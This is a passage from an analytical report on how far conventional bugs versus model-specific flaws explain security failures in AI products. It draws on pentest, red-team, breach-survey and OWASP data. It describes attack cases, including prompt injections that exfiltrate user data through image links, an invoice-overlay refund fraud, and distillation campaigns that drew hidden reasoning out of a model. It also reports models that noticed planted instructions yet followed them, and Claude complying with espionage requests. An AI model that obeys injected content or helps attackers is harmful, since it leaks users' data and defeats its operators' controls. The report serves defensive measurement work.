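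This range narrows if we make the reasonable assumption that the chart shows the seven most common types of finding. Cobalt's LLM labels match an older OWASP list of ten categories, five of which are missing from the chart. Each missing category would then account for at most 2.4% of findings, and all five for at most 12%. That would put the LLM-labelled share at no more than about 50%, and the rest, presumably conventional, between 50% and 62%. Conventional labels therefore probably had a narrow majority, although we can't infer this from SQL injection's place at the top of the chart.

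The sample may be small. Cobalt doesn't give the number of AI findings, but all seven of its percentages are consistent with a total of 165. If that is the total, 32 findings were SQL injection and 24 were insecure output handling, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The labels also don't reliably separate conventional from model-specific causes. Insecure output handling normally involves both. Some of the SQL injections may too, if the testers reached the database through a query the model had written.

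The label "model denial of service" can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a conventional flaw look model-specific. In one of Cobalt's examples, testers overwhelmed a fraud-detection application by sending its API many complicated queries. The fix included a limit on how many requests a user could send. The lack of such a limit is a conventional flaw, and the model was only processing the queries it received.

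### Prompt injection in Cobalt's 2026 data

Two years later the picture looks very different. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), a post by its research director Joe Brinkley, puts prompt injection at 37.6%, more than three times its 2024 share. The post gives a "frequency" and a severity for each category:

| Category | Frequency | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
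| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

Brinkley doesn't define "frequency", which could mean a share of findings or a share of applications. The published numbers suggest it means a share of findings. All of the frequencies are consistent with a total of 402 findings, which would include 151 prompt injections. If 52 of those were high-risk, the severity rate would be 34.4%, as published. The severity rates in the other rows can be reproduced in the same way.

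The listed categories cover about 59% of the total, and none of them is conventional. Brinkley writes that an application with an LLM is still fully open to SQL injection, but gives no figure. SQL injection might have become rarer, or it might be part of the unlisted 41%. Cobalt might also have excluded conventional findings from this analysis. In that case, 37.6% is a share of LLM-labelled findings only and isn't comparable with the 11.5% for 2024. Prompt injection already made up 30% of findings within the five LLM types in the 2024 chart.

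If the figures are comparable, the products may have changed. More assistants now read outside documents and use tools, so testers have more ways to show that a prompt injection does damage.

A change in testing could also produce the whole increase. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) advises companies to treat AI testing as a separate discipline, not a "retrofitted web app checklist". If the 2024 testers had spent longer on prompts and found 69 more prompt injections, with all other findings unchanged, prompt injection would have risen from 19 of 165 findings (11.5%) to 88 of 234 (37.6%). SQL injection's share would have fallen from 19.4% to 13.7% even if no SQL injection flaws had been fixed.

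It is harder to tell whether changes in labelling contributed to the rise. Cobalt still takes its category names from the older OWASP list, so a new list doesn't explain it. But a tester who attacks a database through a model can call the result SQL injection or prompt injection, and testers may have chosen the second label more often as prompt injection became better known. Comparisons with later years may be harder still, because OWASP's August revision reordered its categories and includes one called "hidden context exposure" (Meiri, 2026, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*).

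### How category lists hide flaws

BreachLock, which also sells penetration tests, sorted all of its AI findings into the ten categories of OWASP's 2025 LLM list. Prompt injection accounts for 28%, sensitive information disclosure for 18%, excessive agency for 15% and data or model poisoning for 12%. The ten categories add up to 100%, so this classification leaves no share for conventional vulnerabilities.

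BreachLock still reports conventional flaws, but under other category names. Its description of sensitive information disclosure includes broken access control in document retrieval, and its improper output handling category includes persistent cross-site scripting. BreachLock also lists missing security headers, a routine website misconfiguration, under misinformation.

When BreachLock tests web applications, it uses OWASP's web list instead. Broken access control ranks first in those tests, with 27% of high and critical findings, and the list has no category specific to prompt injection. The same access-control error in the retailer's assistant could therefore appear as a conventional flaw in one chart and an LLM flaw in the other.

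BreachLock's report is also inconsistent about prompt injection. It gives 28% as a share of findings in one place and as a share of applications in another, and elsewhere associates prompt injection with 42% of applications. BreachLock says every AI application it tested had an OWASP LLM vulnerability, but this is less striking because a missing header can count as one.

CyberCX, which also sells penetration tests, classifies findings by root cause, which has the opposite effect. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website that summarized the full report, four root causes account for 97.5% of severe findings across all of CyberCX's tests: configuration and patching, identity and access management, application development, and data security. None of the four is specific to models, so any severe model-specific flaw is counted either under one of them or in the remaining 2.5%.

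CyberCX's testers repeatedly found that developers had put permission rules in the model's instructions instead of in the application's code. The testers used prompts to make the model misidentify them. CyberCX calls this an identity and access problem, and a developer would fix it by moving the check into code. BreachLock would presumably have to give it an LLM label. Under the necessity rule it is a mixed chain, because either a model that resisted the prompts or a permission check in code would have stopped the testers.

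### Red teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA

Some large technology companies have in-house "red teams" that attack AI products to find weaknesses. These teams have less reason than testing firms to promote testing, although their employers sell AI. Their accounts contain useful detail but no count of findings by type.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes more than 80 red-teaming operations at Microsoft between 2021 and October 2024. The red team first identifies the harm a product could do, then works back to how an attacker could cause it. It also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident, so some of its findings involve no attack.

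The team worked mainly on application security in 2021 and later looked increasingly for harmful content, so a tally of its findings by year would partly reflect that change in assignment.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who target only the model may find weaknesses that don't carry over to real products, while testers who ignore databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss important flaws. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions. A second injection, hidden in content the system read, produced a script that called those functions. The team then ran the script and extracted private user data. A tester could report this attack as one finding or several.

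NVIDIA's red team has tested dozens of AI applications before release. Its three most significant findings are the execution of model-written code, poor access control over the documents a model retrieves, and the automatic display of links or images from a model's answer on web pages.

The document problem takes two forms. Sometimes the document store doesn't reproduce the permissions of the original files, for example because the program that copied them could read everything. An employee can then ask an innocent question and get an answer drawn from a file they shouldn't see. This is a conventional flaw, since the model is working correctly. In other cases, too many people can add material to the store, which lets an attacker plant instructions for the model. This is a mixed chain. The display problem, which EchoLeak also exploited, is a mixed chain too.

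At least two of NVIDIA's three leading findings are therefore mixed, and the third can be mixed or conventional. But NVIDIA chose them for their significance, so they don't show what most of its findings were. The team's emphasis has changed since 2024. In TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024), its security architect Richard Harang named insecure plugins and indirect prompt injection as two of the biggest problems. NVIDIA's 2025 account covers similar attacks but describes them mostly by the coding errors that made them possible.

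*Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Kroll, a consultancy that sells AI tests, gives examples that are harder to attribute to an ordinary flaw. It says Kroll completed over 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025 and frequently found prompt injection. One retailer used AI to check photographs of receipts and issue refunds. Kroll's testers placed text over an invoice image, and the system approved the refund at once instead of sending it for human review. At an online pharmacy, they got past a filter and made a chatbot give wrong information about drugs.

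Both cases look model-specific on Kroll's description, although a rule in code that sent every large or unusual claim to a person could also have stopped the refund. A third case mixes conventional and model-specific weaknesses. The testers got malicious code into one of the personalised guides that a health insurance application generated for its users.

### Severity

Cobalt's April 2026 press release, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, reports that 32% of AI findings were high risk, compared with 12% in its overall dataset. Cobalt had reported the same 32% a year earlier, but the two figures may not be independent. The earlier one covers tests from 2022 to 2025 and the newer report draws on "five years" of data, so many of the same findings could be in both.

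Cobalt's 2025 report gives 32% as a share of findings, but *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, the company's Business Wire announcement that year, misstates it as a share of tests.

A high percentage of serious findings can mean that testers recorded few minor ones. Suppose an LLM test and a broader test each uncover four serious flaws, all equally dangerous. If testers also record eight minor problems in the LLM test, 33% of its findings are serious. If they also record 29 minor problems in the broader test, such as old certificates and missing headers, the figure is 12%. The gap between these percentages is almost exactly the one Cobalt reports.

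CyberCX avoids this problem by counting tests with at least one severe finding. Half of its AI tests had one, almost double the rate for web applications. BreachLock, like CyberCX and Cobalt, found a higher rate of severe findings in AI tests than in its other categories, but its rate of critical and high findings was 12.7%, far below Cobalt's 32%.

All three testing companies would benefit if customers believed that AI applications have more serious vulnerabilities, and the products they test aren't a random sample. Many AI applications may be getting their first test, whereas companies often have established websites tested every year. The figures also don't show that model failures explain the difference. In Cobalt's 2026 data, 34.4% of prompt injections were high-risk, only slightly more than the 32% for AI findings in general.

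### Repairs

Cobalt's customers had fixed only 21% of the serious AI flaws in its 2025 data. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) compares this with 68% for cloud flaws, more than 75% for API flaws and 69% for serious flaws overall. By 2026 the AI fix rate had risen to 38.4%, still the lowest for any type of test. The repair time for these flaws rose from 19 days to 36, which Brinkley attributes to teams moving from easy repairs to harder ones.

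Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the low repair rate largely on problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. If that is right, the repair rate gives a rough upper limit on the conventional share. If customers fixed conventional flaws in AI products at the usual rate of 69% and fixed no others, an overall repair rate of 21% would mean that about 30% of the serious findings were conventional (0.21/0.69). The share would be lower if customers also fixed some of the other flaws. For the 2026 repair rate of 38.4%, the limit is 56%.

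The 30% limit is hard to reconcile with the 2024 chart, in which conventional labels probably made up at least half of the findings. The chart includes minor flaws, so the mix among serious ones may have been different. Companies may also be slow to fix conventional flaws in AI products. Cobalt describes teams that are under pressure to release AI features quickly and lack people who know how to repair them. The age of the findings may matter too, because Cobalt's wider dataset goes back to 2017 but its LLM tests only to 2022, so customers have had less time to fix what the LLM tests found. Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), an outside analysis of more than 16,500 Cobalt tests, links faster repairs to continuous testing programmes. Separate repair rates for SQL injection and prompt injection within the AI tests would show whether Ollmann's explanation is right.

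## Breach reports, exposure disclosures and incident collections

Breach reports describe what attackers did, rather than what a penetration tester found they could do, so they are the most direct evidence for the claim that ordinary bugs cause most breaches of AI products. But people use "AI breach" for three kinds of event: an attack on an AI product, an attack in which criminals used AI as a tool, and a leak in which an employee pasted company data into an AI service. Only the first kind is evidence about flaws in AI products, and much of the published data concerns the other two.

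There are four main kinds of evidence about real attacks and exposures, which differ in where the cases come from and who decides what caused them:

| Kind of evidence | Who supplies the cases | Who assigns the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of breached firms | Organisations that take part | People at those organisations, in their answers |
| Investigators' case collection | Incident response firms, insurers, police and others | Investigators, whose accounts analysts convert into shared codes |
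| Security firm's disclosure | The firm that found the flaw or exposed data | The same firm, though the owner may disagree |
| List of exploited vulnerabilities | The list's maintainer, from evidence of attacks | Whoever wrote the CVE record |

### IBM's survey of breached firms

IBM publishes a yearly report on the cost of data breaches with the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Because every organisation in the sample had a breach, the survey can't be used to estimate how often companies with AI products suffer one.

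In the previous edition, IBM (2025) reported that 13% of 600 breached organisations, or about 78, had breaches of AI models or applications. Of these, 97% lacked proper AI access controls, meaning rules about who or what may use an AI system and what it may do. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives the 2026 figure as 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident. If the two groups were the same size, the difference would be about four companies.

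Such high percentages seem to show that missing controls caused the breaches. To test this, we would need to know how many of the other companies also lacked the controls. Suppose 100 of the 602 had an AI incident, 92 of them without controls. The table shows how much the result depends on the remaining 502:

| Other companies without controls | AI incident rate without controls | AI incident rate with controls |
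|---|---|---|
| 462 of 502 (92%) | 92 of 554 (17%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| 251 of 502 (50%) | 92 of 343 (27%) | 8 of 259 (3%) |

In the top row, companies with and without controls have AI incidents equally often, so the 92% is not evidence of what caused the incidents. In the bottom row, companies without controls have them almost nine times as often. Even that would not prove causation, because companies that set up access controls for AI may also have larger security teams or connect their assistants to less sensitive data, and either could explain the lower rate.

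A company can also lack a control that had nothing to do with its breach. The retailer might have no rule about which employees can edit the assistant's instructions, but such a rule would not have stopped a customer from reading a stranger's chat by changing a number.

Even when the missing control mattered, its absence doesn't show whether the flaw was conventional. If the retailer's refund tool had no limit on what the assistant could pay out, a survey respondent could truthfully report a lack of AI access controls after the white-text letter led to a false refund. They could give the same answer after a breach in which the model worked correctly. The 92% figure is therefore possible whether all of the breaches were conventional or all of them required a model failure.

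Joos writes that the problem rarely starts with the model. The survey also found that attackers got into about a fifth of the affected companies through a compromised API, a linked application or a misconfigured cloud service. These routes are conventional, but attackers got into the other four-fifths or so some other way, which might or might not have been through the model.

Joos also reports that it made almost no difference whether a company ran an open-source or a proprietary model. We would expect this if most of the flaws were outside the model, but also if both kinds of model follow hidden instructions about equally often.

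Some of the breaches in the survey involved model-specific attacks. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach by model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Model inversion breaches may tend to cost more, but one or two expensive cases can heavily affect the average if the group is small, and the cost per breach doesn't show how common the attack was.

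Other AI figures from the survey don't concern flaws in AI products. IBM reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonation and malware made with AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that incidents involving "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's approval, more than doubled to 43% of security incidents. An employee can leak a customer list through an unapproved AI tool even if the tool has no flaws.

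### Verizon's case collection

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a much larger dataset than IBM's. It covers November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on almost 100 contributors, including incident response companies, forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches.

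Verizon converts these accounts into a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, what they affected and how. The actions fall into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Within each category, analysts can record a more specific action, such as SQL injection. The shared vocabulary makes cases from different investigators comparable, but Verizon notes that secrecy often keeps it from learning all the details of an incident.

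Verizon's dataset is large, but it isn't a random sample. This year Verizon collected more cases in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity, so the mix of causes depends partly on which campaigns it could collect cases from.

Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely received data. In the invented year at the retailer, attackers used one conventional flaw to read 40 private chats and one model-specific flaw to obtain $900 in false refunds. Reading the chats counts as a breach, but the refunds are at most an incident because they involved no disclosure of data. Counting only breaches would therefore give a conventional share of 100%, although only half of the exploited flaws were conventional.

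Verizon's best-known figures describe how attackers first got in. Exploited vulnerabilities began 31% of breaches, phishing 16%, abuse of stolen credentials 13% and pretexting 6%. Pretexting means using an invented story, often by phone, to persuade the victim to do something. About a third of breaches began in other ways. None of the four categories is specific to AI, and the 31% covers flaws in any kind of software.

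These percentages exclude breaches caused by error or misuse. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 31% as a share of all breaches, but it is a share of about 20,000 breaches. It would be about 28% of the 22,345 breaches in the report's breakdown of attackers. The exclusion matters for AI products because a breach caused by accidentally leaving a database of chats open to the internet counts as an error, so it would not appear among the entry routes even though it is conventional.

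The share of breaches attributed to stolen credentials depends heavily on the rule for choosing a cause. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, but as the first step in only 13%. Last year's figure for the first step was 22%. This year's would have been 16% if Verizon had not added pretexting as a separate category, because some attackers talk their way in and then use stolen credentials. Similarly, if a prompt injection led to stolen credentials, an analyst who recorded only the first step would count just the injection, while one who recorded every step would also count the stolen credentials.

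Verizon's AI figures come from separate datasets and mostly concern attackers and employees. Anthropic supplied data on 793 attackers it caught misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 known techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare ones. When attackers asked for help getting into a system, 44% of the techniques involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities.

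This suggests that attackers mainly use AI to do familiar things faster, which could increase the number of attacks on conventional flaws in every kind of product. But it doesn't show how attackers break into products that contain a model. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught, and the company rated fewer than 1% of them high or critical risks.

To study employees' use of AI, Verizon examined 858,440 events in which security software detected data going to AI services without approval. Source code was the most common type of data. Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The 45% figure includes approved tools, but a summary line in the press release describes it as use of unapproved ones.

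The press release also introduced the main result with the phrase "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) described the 31% as breaches through "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Verizon's 31% included breaches through any vulnerability, however the attackers found it. A reader who saw only the headline could conclude that nearly a third of breaches involved AI.

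Calculating the conventional share for AI products from Verizon's cases would require knowing which victims were running an AI product and whether the attacker went through it. Verizon removes identifying details from the data, and says it couldn't match well-known breaches to its records even if it had private information about them.

### Disclosures of exposed data

Security firms also publish their own discoveries, such as a database that anyone on the internet could read or a chatbot that leaked its users' messages. The firm itself tests the flaw and writes the explanation. As with tests of running applications, the results depend on where the firm looks and what it looks for, so they can't show which kind of flaw is more common.

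Exposure disclosures often contain more technical detail than a breach survey, so they are easier to classify by cause, but they are weaker evidence of harm. The firm that reports an exposure knows it could reach the data but usually can't tell whether anyone else did, because only the owner has the access logs. Verizon's definition of a breach excludes potential exposures.

The difference can be large, as Verizon's data on cloud accounts suggests. In one dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) at a company that rents out computing infrastructure. Many of these organisations may never have had a breach through that account. The figure for Snowflake, a data storage company, was only 14%. Verizon thinks most of Snowflake's customers had reacted to a widely reported campaign against accounts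 there.

Organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions that Verizon's research partner found in third-party cloud environments. AI products use the same cloud services, so they probably have many of the same weaknesses, but the eight-month figure covers cloud customers in general.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, so it is better evidence of real attacks than a list of all CVEs. It had 1,526 entries in February 2026, and one of Verizon's research partners had detected attacks on 991 of them (65%) in the previous 12 months.

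The catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE, and Verizon acknowledges that attackers also exploit flaws without one. The catalogue will therefore usually omit attacks on one company's own assistant, such as the retailer's, whether the flaw was conventional or model-specific.

Age also affects which products appear. Nearly half of the exploited entries were attacked almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Only 20% of this group have CVEs from 2024 or 2025. Most of the remaining 80% therefore date from before companies widely used LLM products, so a low number of AI entries would partly reflect how new those products are.

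Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI classified 2.7% of the CVEs from 2018 to 2025 as AI-related. If attackers exploited AI-related flaws at the same rate as others, about 41 of the catalogue's 1,526 entries would be AI-related. A much lower count would suggest that attackers had exploited AI-related flaws at a lower rate, although the comparison is rough because the catalogue also contains flaws from before 2018.

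Even 41 entries would be too few to measure the model-specific share precisely. About half of TrendAI's AI-related CVEs concern graphics processors and similar hardware. At that rate, only about 20 of the 41 would be in other AI software. If two of those depended on a model failure, the share would be 10%, but one more or one fewer would change it to 15% or 5%.

The catalogue does show that attackers exploit flaws even when a fix exists. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities that scanners found in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days. Conventional flaws are usually easier to repair than prompt injection, but many remain open long enough for an attacker to exploit them.

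### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

The clearest breach in this group involved Drift, Salesloft's chat product for sales websites. Drift connected to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, through OAuth tokens. These tokens let one program use another without a password. According to Verizon, attackers compromised the tokens, or the keys for making them, and used them to take customers' data from Salesforce.

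The Drift breach was conventional because the attack did not depend on how the chatbot responded. Even a perfectly reliable model would not have protected the tokens. Verizon attributes many of the well-known 2025 breaches through cloud suppliers to similar causes, including missing multifactor authentication, credentials that companies failed to replace and accounts with too many permissions.

The campaign also shows how the unit of counting affects breach statistics. An analyst could count the compromise at Salesloft as one breach or count every customer that lost data. Suppose a collection contains ten breaches of AI products, five conventional and five model-specific. One of the conventional breaches affected 100 customers, and the other nine breaches affected one customer each. Counting victims instead of breaches would raise the conventional share from 50% to 95% (104 of 109).

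In two other cases, attackers used AI as a tool against other targets. Verizon cites Anthropic's account of a state-sponsored espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. Claw Times reports that attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies from late December 2025. OWASP listed the Mexican case among eight major AI security incidents for early 2026.

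If Claude should have refused the attackers' requests, its compliance was a model failure. But the attacked systems belonged to other organisations and could have been targeted whether or not they contained any AI. Counting these cases as breaches of AI products would be a mistake, because Claude was the attackers' tool and the flaws were in the victims' systems.

The remaining three cases are researchers' discoveries that appeared earlier:

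| Case | Target was an AI product | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | Conventional: compromised tokens | Attackers took customers' data |
| Eurostar chatbot | Yes | Conventional flaws, one of which could form a mixed chain | None reported |
| Lenovo chatbot | Yes | Mixed: prompt injection and cross-site scripting | None reported |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Yes | Mixed | No evidence that attackers used it |
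| Espionage campaign using Claude | No | Misuse of a model as a tool | Espionage against other organisations |
| Mexican government agencies | No | Misuse of a model as a tool | Breach of government systems |

Of the four cases that targeted AI products, the only one with confirmed victims was conventional, while two of the three that researchers found required a model failure. This is consistent with attackers still preferring conventional methods. But these are well-known cases rather than a sample, and researchers have more reason than criminals to demonstrate a new kind of attack, since a criminal who already has a working token doesn't need to manipulate a model.

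### OWASP's incident collection

OWASP's 2026 ranking for LLM applications used a far larger set of 7,714 records from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP used automated classifiers to select the 6,639 records (86%) that had enough detail to sort. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) calls the records real-world incidents, which is a loose description of entries that only document a flaw.

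OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) presents the result as a guide to the most critical risks. It is mostly a ranking of expert opinion, since practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the final order and describes where votes and incidents differed. The last column below applies this report's definitions to each category:

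| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Votes compared with incidents | Could a conventional flaw alone fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in votes, outside the top ten in incidents | No |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Close agreement | Yes, such as a missing ownership check |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Close agreement | No, the harmful action follows from a model's output |
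| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Not specified | Yes, such as an outdated library |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Not specified | Yes, if analysts include unsafe file loading |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Votes drove the rise | Yes, such as no limit on requests |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom in votes, near the top in incidents | No, and there may be no attacker |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Not specified | Yes, such as a server that exposes stored instructions |
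| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Not specified | Yes, such as missing permissions in a document store |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Not specified | No, it involves a model's output |

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to practitioners' weighting. Mend.io also writes that, according to the incident record, the most expensive failures involve no attacker. But OWASP ranked the incident data by how often each problem occurred, so a high position for misinformation doesn't show that it was expensive.

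The vote's 75% weight alone doesn't explain how prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the rankings, prompt injection would have averaged 3.5 with ranks of first in votes and eleventh in incidents (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second in both, would have averaged 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have combined scores rather than ranks, so a large enough lead in the vote could outweigh a very low incident count.

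The categories are a bigger problem than the weights for measuring causes. Six of the ten can include conventional flaws that an attacker could exploit without any model failure. The sensitive information disclosure category would include both the retailer's missing ownership check and an attack like EchoLeak, because both reveal private data. The high number of disclosure incidents is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that ordinary bugs dominate.

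The low count for prompt injection is also ambiguous, because a classifier might sort an injection that made an agent delete files under excessive agency, based on the outcome. OWASP also has a separate list for AI agents. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models that serve as components of an application, while the agent list covers models that act through tools and remember earlier sessions. Many mixed chains could fit either list.

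The new edition has an appendix that links its categories to CWE and eight other frameworks. Security teams can use it to find the right guidance but not to classify individual records, because a single category, such as supply chain, can correspond to many coding errors.

OWASP could estimate how much of its incident collection depends on model failures by reviewing a random sample of 400 of its 6,639 records. Reviewers would remove records with no attacker or security flaw and sort the rest into conventional only, mixed and model only. If most of the 400 remained, each category's share would have a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points. The estimate would describe OWASP's collection, not all attacks on AI products.

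## Why attacks on model behaviour seldom appear in breach figures

Prompt injection ranks low in OWASP's incident records, perhaps because attackers seldom use it, or perhaps because successful attacks leave too little evidence for anyone to count them.

### A hidden instruction in a letter

Suppose an attacker opens an account with the retailer and uploads a complaint letter. The letter contains an instruction, in white text, for the assistant to put customers' details into the web address of an image, much as in EchoLeak. Another customer then asks about a late parcel, and the server happens to retrieve the attacker's letter along with that customer's order.

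| Step | What the retailer might log | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uploads the letter | Account, time and file name | Any sign of the hidden line, unless someone looks for it |
| The server sends the letter and the order to the model | The customer's question | The list of documents in the prompt, unless the retailer saves whole prompts |
| The model puts the customer's name and address in an image link | The reply | The reason the model added the link |
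| The customer's browser loads the image | Usually nothing | The request, which goes straight from the browser to the attacker's server |

The retailer could save every prompt in full, but the archive would hold customers' letters and addresses, giving attackers another target. EU data protection law also lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it.

Nobody has an obvious reason to complain, because the customer gets a correct answer about the parcel and the image can be too small to see. The attack causes no failed login, crash or odd database query. In some products there isn't even a conversation to review, because an injection may work without any input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

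The model might itself flag the hidden line, but not reliably. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, gave 13 models real web pages with planted instructions and asked for a summary. Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs, and small open-source models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but still followed it.

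Suppose the customer then receives a scam message that quotes the order number, and complains. The retailer has to trace the leaked address, which could also have come from the courier, a stolen password or an employee. Even if an investigator finds the strange link in a saved reply, the letter may be gone. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked 4,608 injections they had found in the HTML elements of web pages, and 1,583 (34%) no longer appeared. Replaying the conversation may not settle the matter either, because a model can answer differently the next time and its supplier may have replaced it.

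While an attacker is exploiting the retailer's missing ownership check, the attack is almost as hard to notice as one on a model's behaviour, because a request for chat 5108 looks like a request for chat 5107. But once the retailer learns of the flaw, it can identify the victims by searching its logs for every request in which the account didn't own the conversation. No equally simple search can find every answer in which a model followed a stranger's instruction.

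An analyst who does establish the cause still has to choose a category for it. Using Verizon's vocabulary, they would probably record the attack as hacking, or as an error if the retailer reported only that a badly configured page had leaked an address. Only a more detailed code or a note would then record the model's role.

### An open database is easier to prove

If the retailer leaves a backup of the same records on an open cloud server, anyone who scans the internet can find it, open it without a password, count the records and take a screenshot. A second person can repeat the check. A researcher can publish the discovery even if the retailer refuses to comment. The cause is a setting that the retailer can look up.

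An outsider who suspects that an AI assistant is vulnerable would have to attack it to confirm this, perhaps without permission. Security firms that want findings to publish therefore have good reason to look for open databases instead.

### When the law requires a report

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

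The stolen address meets this definition just as it would if someone had copied it from an open database. But the retailer in the example must be "aware" of the breach before it has to notify anyone, and it may never reach the point of being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which is how EU regulators interpret the term. If it does, its notification must cover the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the response, all of which it could describe without mentioning a model.

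Organisations may have to report fewer breaches in future. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting notifications to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

Under US securities rules, only companies that file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They must do so within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. An incident is an unauthorised event, or a series of related ones, that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or the information in them. The theft of one customer's address would almost never be material, but the theft of 100,000 addresses using the same letter might be.

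Neither rule depends on whether the attacker went through a model. Several kinds of harm to AI products still fall outside one or both:

| Event | Report to an EU regulator | Disclosure to US investors |
|---|---|---|
| An injection sends a customer's address to an attacker | Yes, unless risk to the customer is unlikely | Only if material |
| An injection causes $900 in false refunds | Usually not, if no personal data leaks or changes | No, too small |
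| A user extracts the system prompt | Not unless it contains personal data | Only if material, which is unlikely |
| Hidden text makes an assistant recommend one product | Usually not | Only if it counts as an incident and is material |
| A competitor copies a model's abilities through many queries | Not unless the answers reveal personal data | Only if it counts as an incident and is material |

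Google wrote in February 2026 that model extraction, in which someone copies a model's abilities, doesn't typically put average users at risk, because it doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services. The US rule defines an incident by the same three properties. A developer that took this view of its own model would probably conclude that it had nothing to disclose, even though the copying could cost it far more than most data breaches.

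### Copying a model through its own interface

Developers' own reports show that large-scale exploitation can take place without entering breach figures. They describe distillation, in which a company trains one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but object when a competitor does it through fraudulent accounts and against their terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than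 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million a day. Google's February post describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini.

Anthropic explains that a single prompt in such a campaign can look harmless. One example it gives is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern becomes visible only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

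A campaign against OpenAI in July was even harder to detect from any one account. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators manipulated the model into revealing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. A breach dataset built around stolen records would have no category for this kind of attack.

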